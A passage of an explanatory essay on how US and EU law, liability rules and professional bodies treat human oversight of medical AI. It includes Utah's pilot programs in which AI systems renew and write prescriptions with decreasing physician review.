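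The FDA is considering a further approach for medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess the risks of these devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a framework that rates a device on how independently it acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby whose members include device makers, supports the general idea but wants refinements.

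Such a framework would distinguish a program that orders blood tests on its own from one that stops insulin on its own, as the limits suggested for the woman with diabetes did. Under the 2016 exemption, neither scale alone determines whether software is a device.

### European rules on oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. As Pozzi and colleagues quote it, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able "to disregard, override or reverse the output" or to decide not to use the system in a particular situation. The requirement applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

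This is a duty to make it possible to override the system. It doesn't require a doctor to form her own opinion first or to approve every output before it takes effect. A system that acted by default could comply if the doctor overseeing it had a real opportunity to intervene. With an opaque genome classifier, it would be hard to give her a sensible reason to do so.

The duty also does not yet apply to most systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law moved the AI Act's high-risk obligations to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover.

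Pozzi and colleagues think rules of this kind pay too little attention to the harm an override can do. They cite a 2015 rollercoaster accident at Alton Towers in England, where staff overruled a computerized safety system and five people were seriously injured. They found little documentation of patients harmed because a doctor overruled a correct AI output, and consider the problem under-researched. A hospital that records only the algorithm's mistakes won't discover how often its doctors are wrong to overrule it.

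### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law can apply even when a person formally makes the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, including one for explicit consent, and stricter conditions apply to health and genetic data.

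In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, while banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person.

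If the woman with diabetes lived in Germany, a laboratory might calculate her genetic score and send it to her doctor. If the doctor always prescribed according to the score, his or her position would be somewhat like the bank's, and a court might treat the laboratory's calculation as the decision. A doctor who also weighed the antibody tests, the insulin measurements and the holiday story would have a good argument that the score hadn't decided her treatment. The comparison is uncertain because the court was ruling on credit and contracts, not diagnosis.

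The American and European rules both consider how heavily the human relies on the software. The FDA considers whether the developer intends the professional to rely primarily on the recommendation, whereas the test in the SCHUFA judgment is what the recipient does with the score. A developer could truthfully say that its program was designed to support a doctor's judgment, even if overworked doctors accepted every result.

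The better a score's track record, the more reason a doctor has to follow it, and the more likely it is that her decision would count as drawing strongly on it. The law allows exceptions, so the score may still be used. But the patient may then gain safeguards that would not apply if the score played a minor part, such as the right to have a person intervene and to contest the outcome.

### Liability for following or rejecting advice

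In the United States and many other countries, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below that of a reasonably competent doctor and caused harm. A court would ask what a competent doctor would have done with the information available, so following an algorithm isn't a complete defense, and rejecting one isn't automatically negligent.

A doctor's accountability for using or ignoring a genetic score depends partly on ordinary practice. If few hospitals use the score, a doctor who relies on it to treat a patient may have to explain why she departed from the usual tests. If most hospitals come to use it, a doctor who ignores it will have more to explain. The same choice could therefore become riskier or safer for the doctor even if the score's accuracy doesn't change.

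Rejecting an algorithm's advice may also leave more visible evidence than following it. Suppose an algorithm rates a patient with chest pain as high risk, and the doctor sends him home because she has learned something reassuring that isn't in his record. If he has a heart attack, his lawyer can produce the algorithm's warning, while the doctor's reason exists only in her memory. She can protect herself by writing the reason down, which would also make it available to the next doctor and perhaps to the algorithm. This is harder for a nurse who is worried about a patient but can't easily say why.

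Fear of liability could push doctors to follow a program's advice when they have good reason to reject it, or to order more tests whenever they disagree with it. Neither response shows that giving doctors the final say is a mistake, but a hospital that wants them to use it well has to support reasonable overrides as well as investigate bad ones.

### What professional bodies ask for

The World Medical Association makes the strongest demand. Its 2025 statement calls for a licensed physician to review every AI output before it affects care. Pozzi and colleagues quote several other bodies that make similar-sounding but different demands.

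The American Medical Association recommended in 2024 that, "with few exceptions", a human should be able to intervene in or override an AI model's output. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance also calls for clinicians to be able to override AI decisions. Under either position, a program could in principle act first if a clinician could reverse what it did. The Montreal Declaration of 2018 goes further for decisions that affect a person's life or quality of life, requiring a human to make the final decision where time and circumstances permit.

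Requiring a doctor to review every output may be reasonable when a program proposes brain surgery, but a doctor who has to approve each small change to an insulin dose may start approving them without reading them. Professional bodies that argue for supervision also have an interest in preserving their members' work. Their arguments may still be sound, but they would be more persuasive if the bodies said what evidence would lead them to accept less supervision.

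### Prescriptions without a physician in Utah

Utah has begun testing how much supervision an AI system needs when it renews prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a program from the company Doctronic for people with chronic conditions. Patients confirm that they are in the state, and the system reviews their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It can then send a renewal directly to a pharmacy or refer the patient to a physician. At launch, the program covered 190 common drugs and excluded pain medication, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injectables.

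Physicians were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the system would renew prescriptions in that class on its own. Doctronic reported that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but the company had reviewed those cases itself.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the first five months as percentages.

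| What the AI did | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Referred the case to a physician | Agreed that this was appropriate | 193 |
| Referred the case to a physician | Thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The 65 requests in the second row matter most for autonomous use, because without a review those renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Many might have been harmless, since a physician can want a recent blood test without having found that the prescription is dangerous. The physicians' agreement on the other 655 doesn't prove that those were safe either, because they relied on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient hadn't mentioned dizzy spells, for example, both the AI and the physician could have missed them.

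In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the program, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterward. It argued that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient, checking for side effects and new drug interactions, and sometimes adjusting the dose. The state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, and that the system couldn't change treatment plans, start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances. The state later dropped two drugs from the list but kept the program, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

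Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements for the program and the FDA signaled that it didn't plan to intervene. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that the FDA considered the matter outside its authority. That seems to conflict with the agency's guidance, which classifies software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. A former FDA chief counsel suggested that the agency might defer to the state, as it had on medical marijuana.

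Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician. A company can therefore take on financial responsibility for an algorithm's mistakes, though it may not take on all of it. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. She also warned that vendors might significantly change a system after it has been accepted, without the scrutiny it first received.

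Utah announced three more pilots in October 2026. A 2024 state law lets officials agree not to enforce certain rules against a participating company (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). August AI will authorize refills for stable adults after checking for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and signs of suicidal thinking. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor disorders. The state also made agreements about future pilots with two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

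The third company, Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals to new prescriptions. According to HealthDay, its app scans a patient's face, scores the acne, considers the medical history, and prescribes one of eight topical treatments. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI sends them, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they are sent. From then on, the physician checks at least 10% once a month.

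A review before a prescription goes out can stop a mistake, while a later one can only limit its effects and help prevent the next. Spot checks can also miss rare errors. If three of 300 prescriptions in a month were wrong and a physician checked 30 at random, the sample would have about a 73% chance of including none of the errors. Nolla's chief executive argues that the risks are low because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Patients can usually notice these, but they couldn't notice an error in a genetic score.

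Each Nolla prescription will still carry a clinician's name, even though no person writes it. After the first 500 patients, most of these prescriptions could go out without a physician checking them. If a cream harms a patient, they can call the clinician named on the label, but that clinician may have had no part in choosing it.
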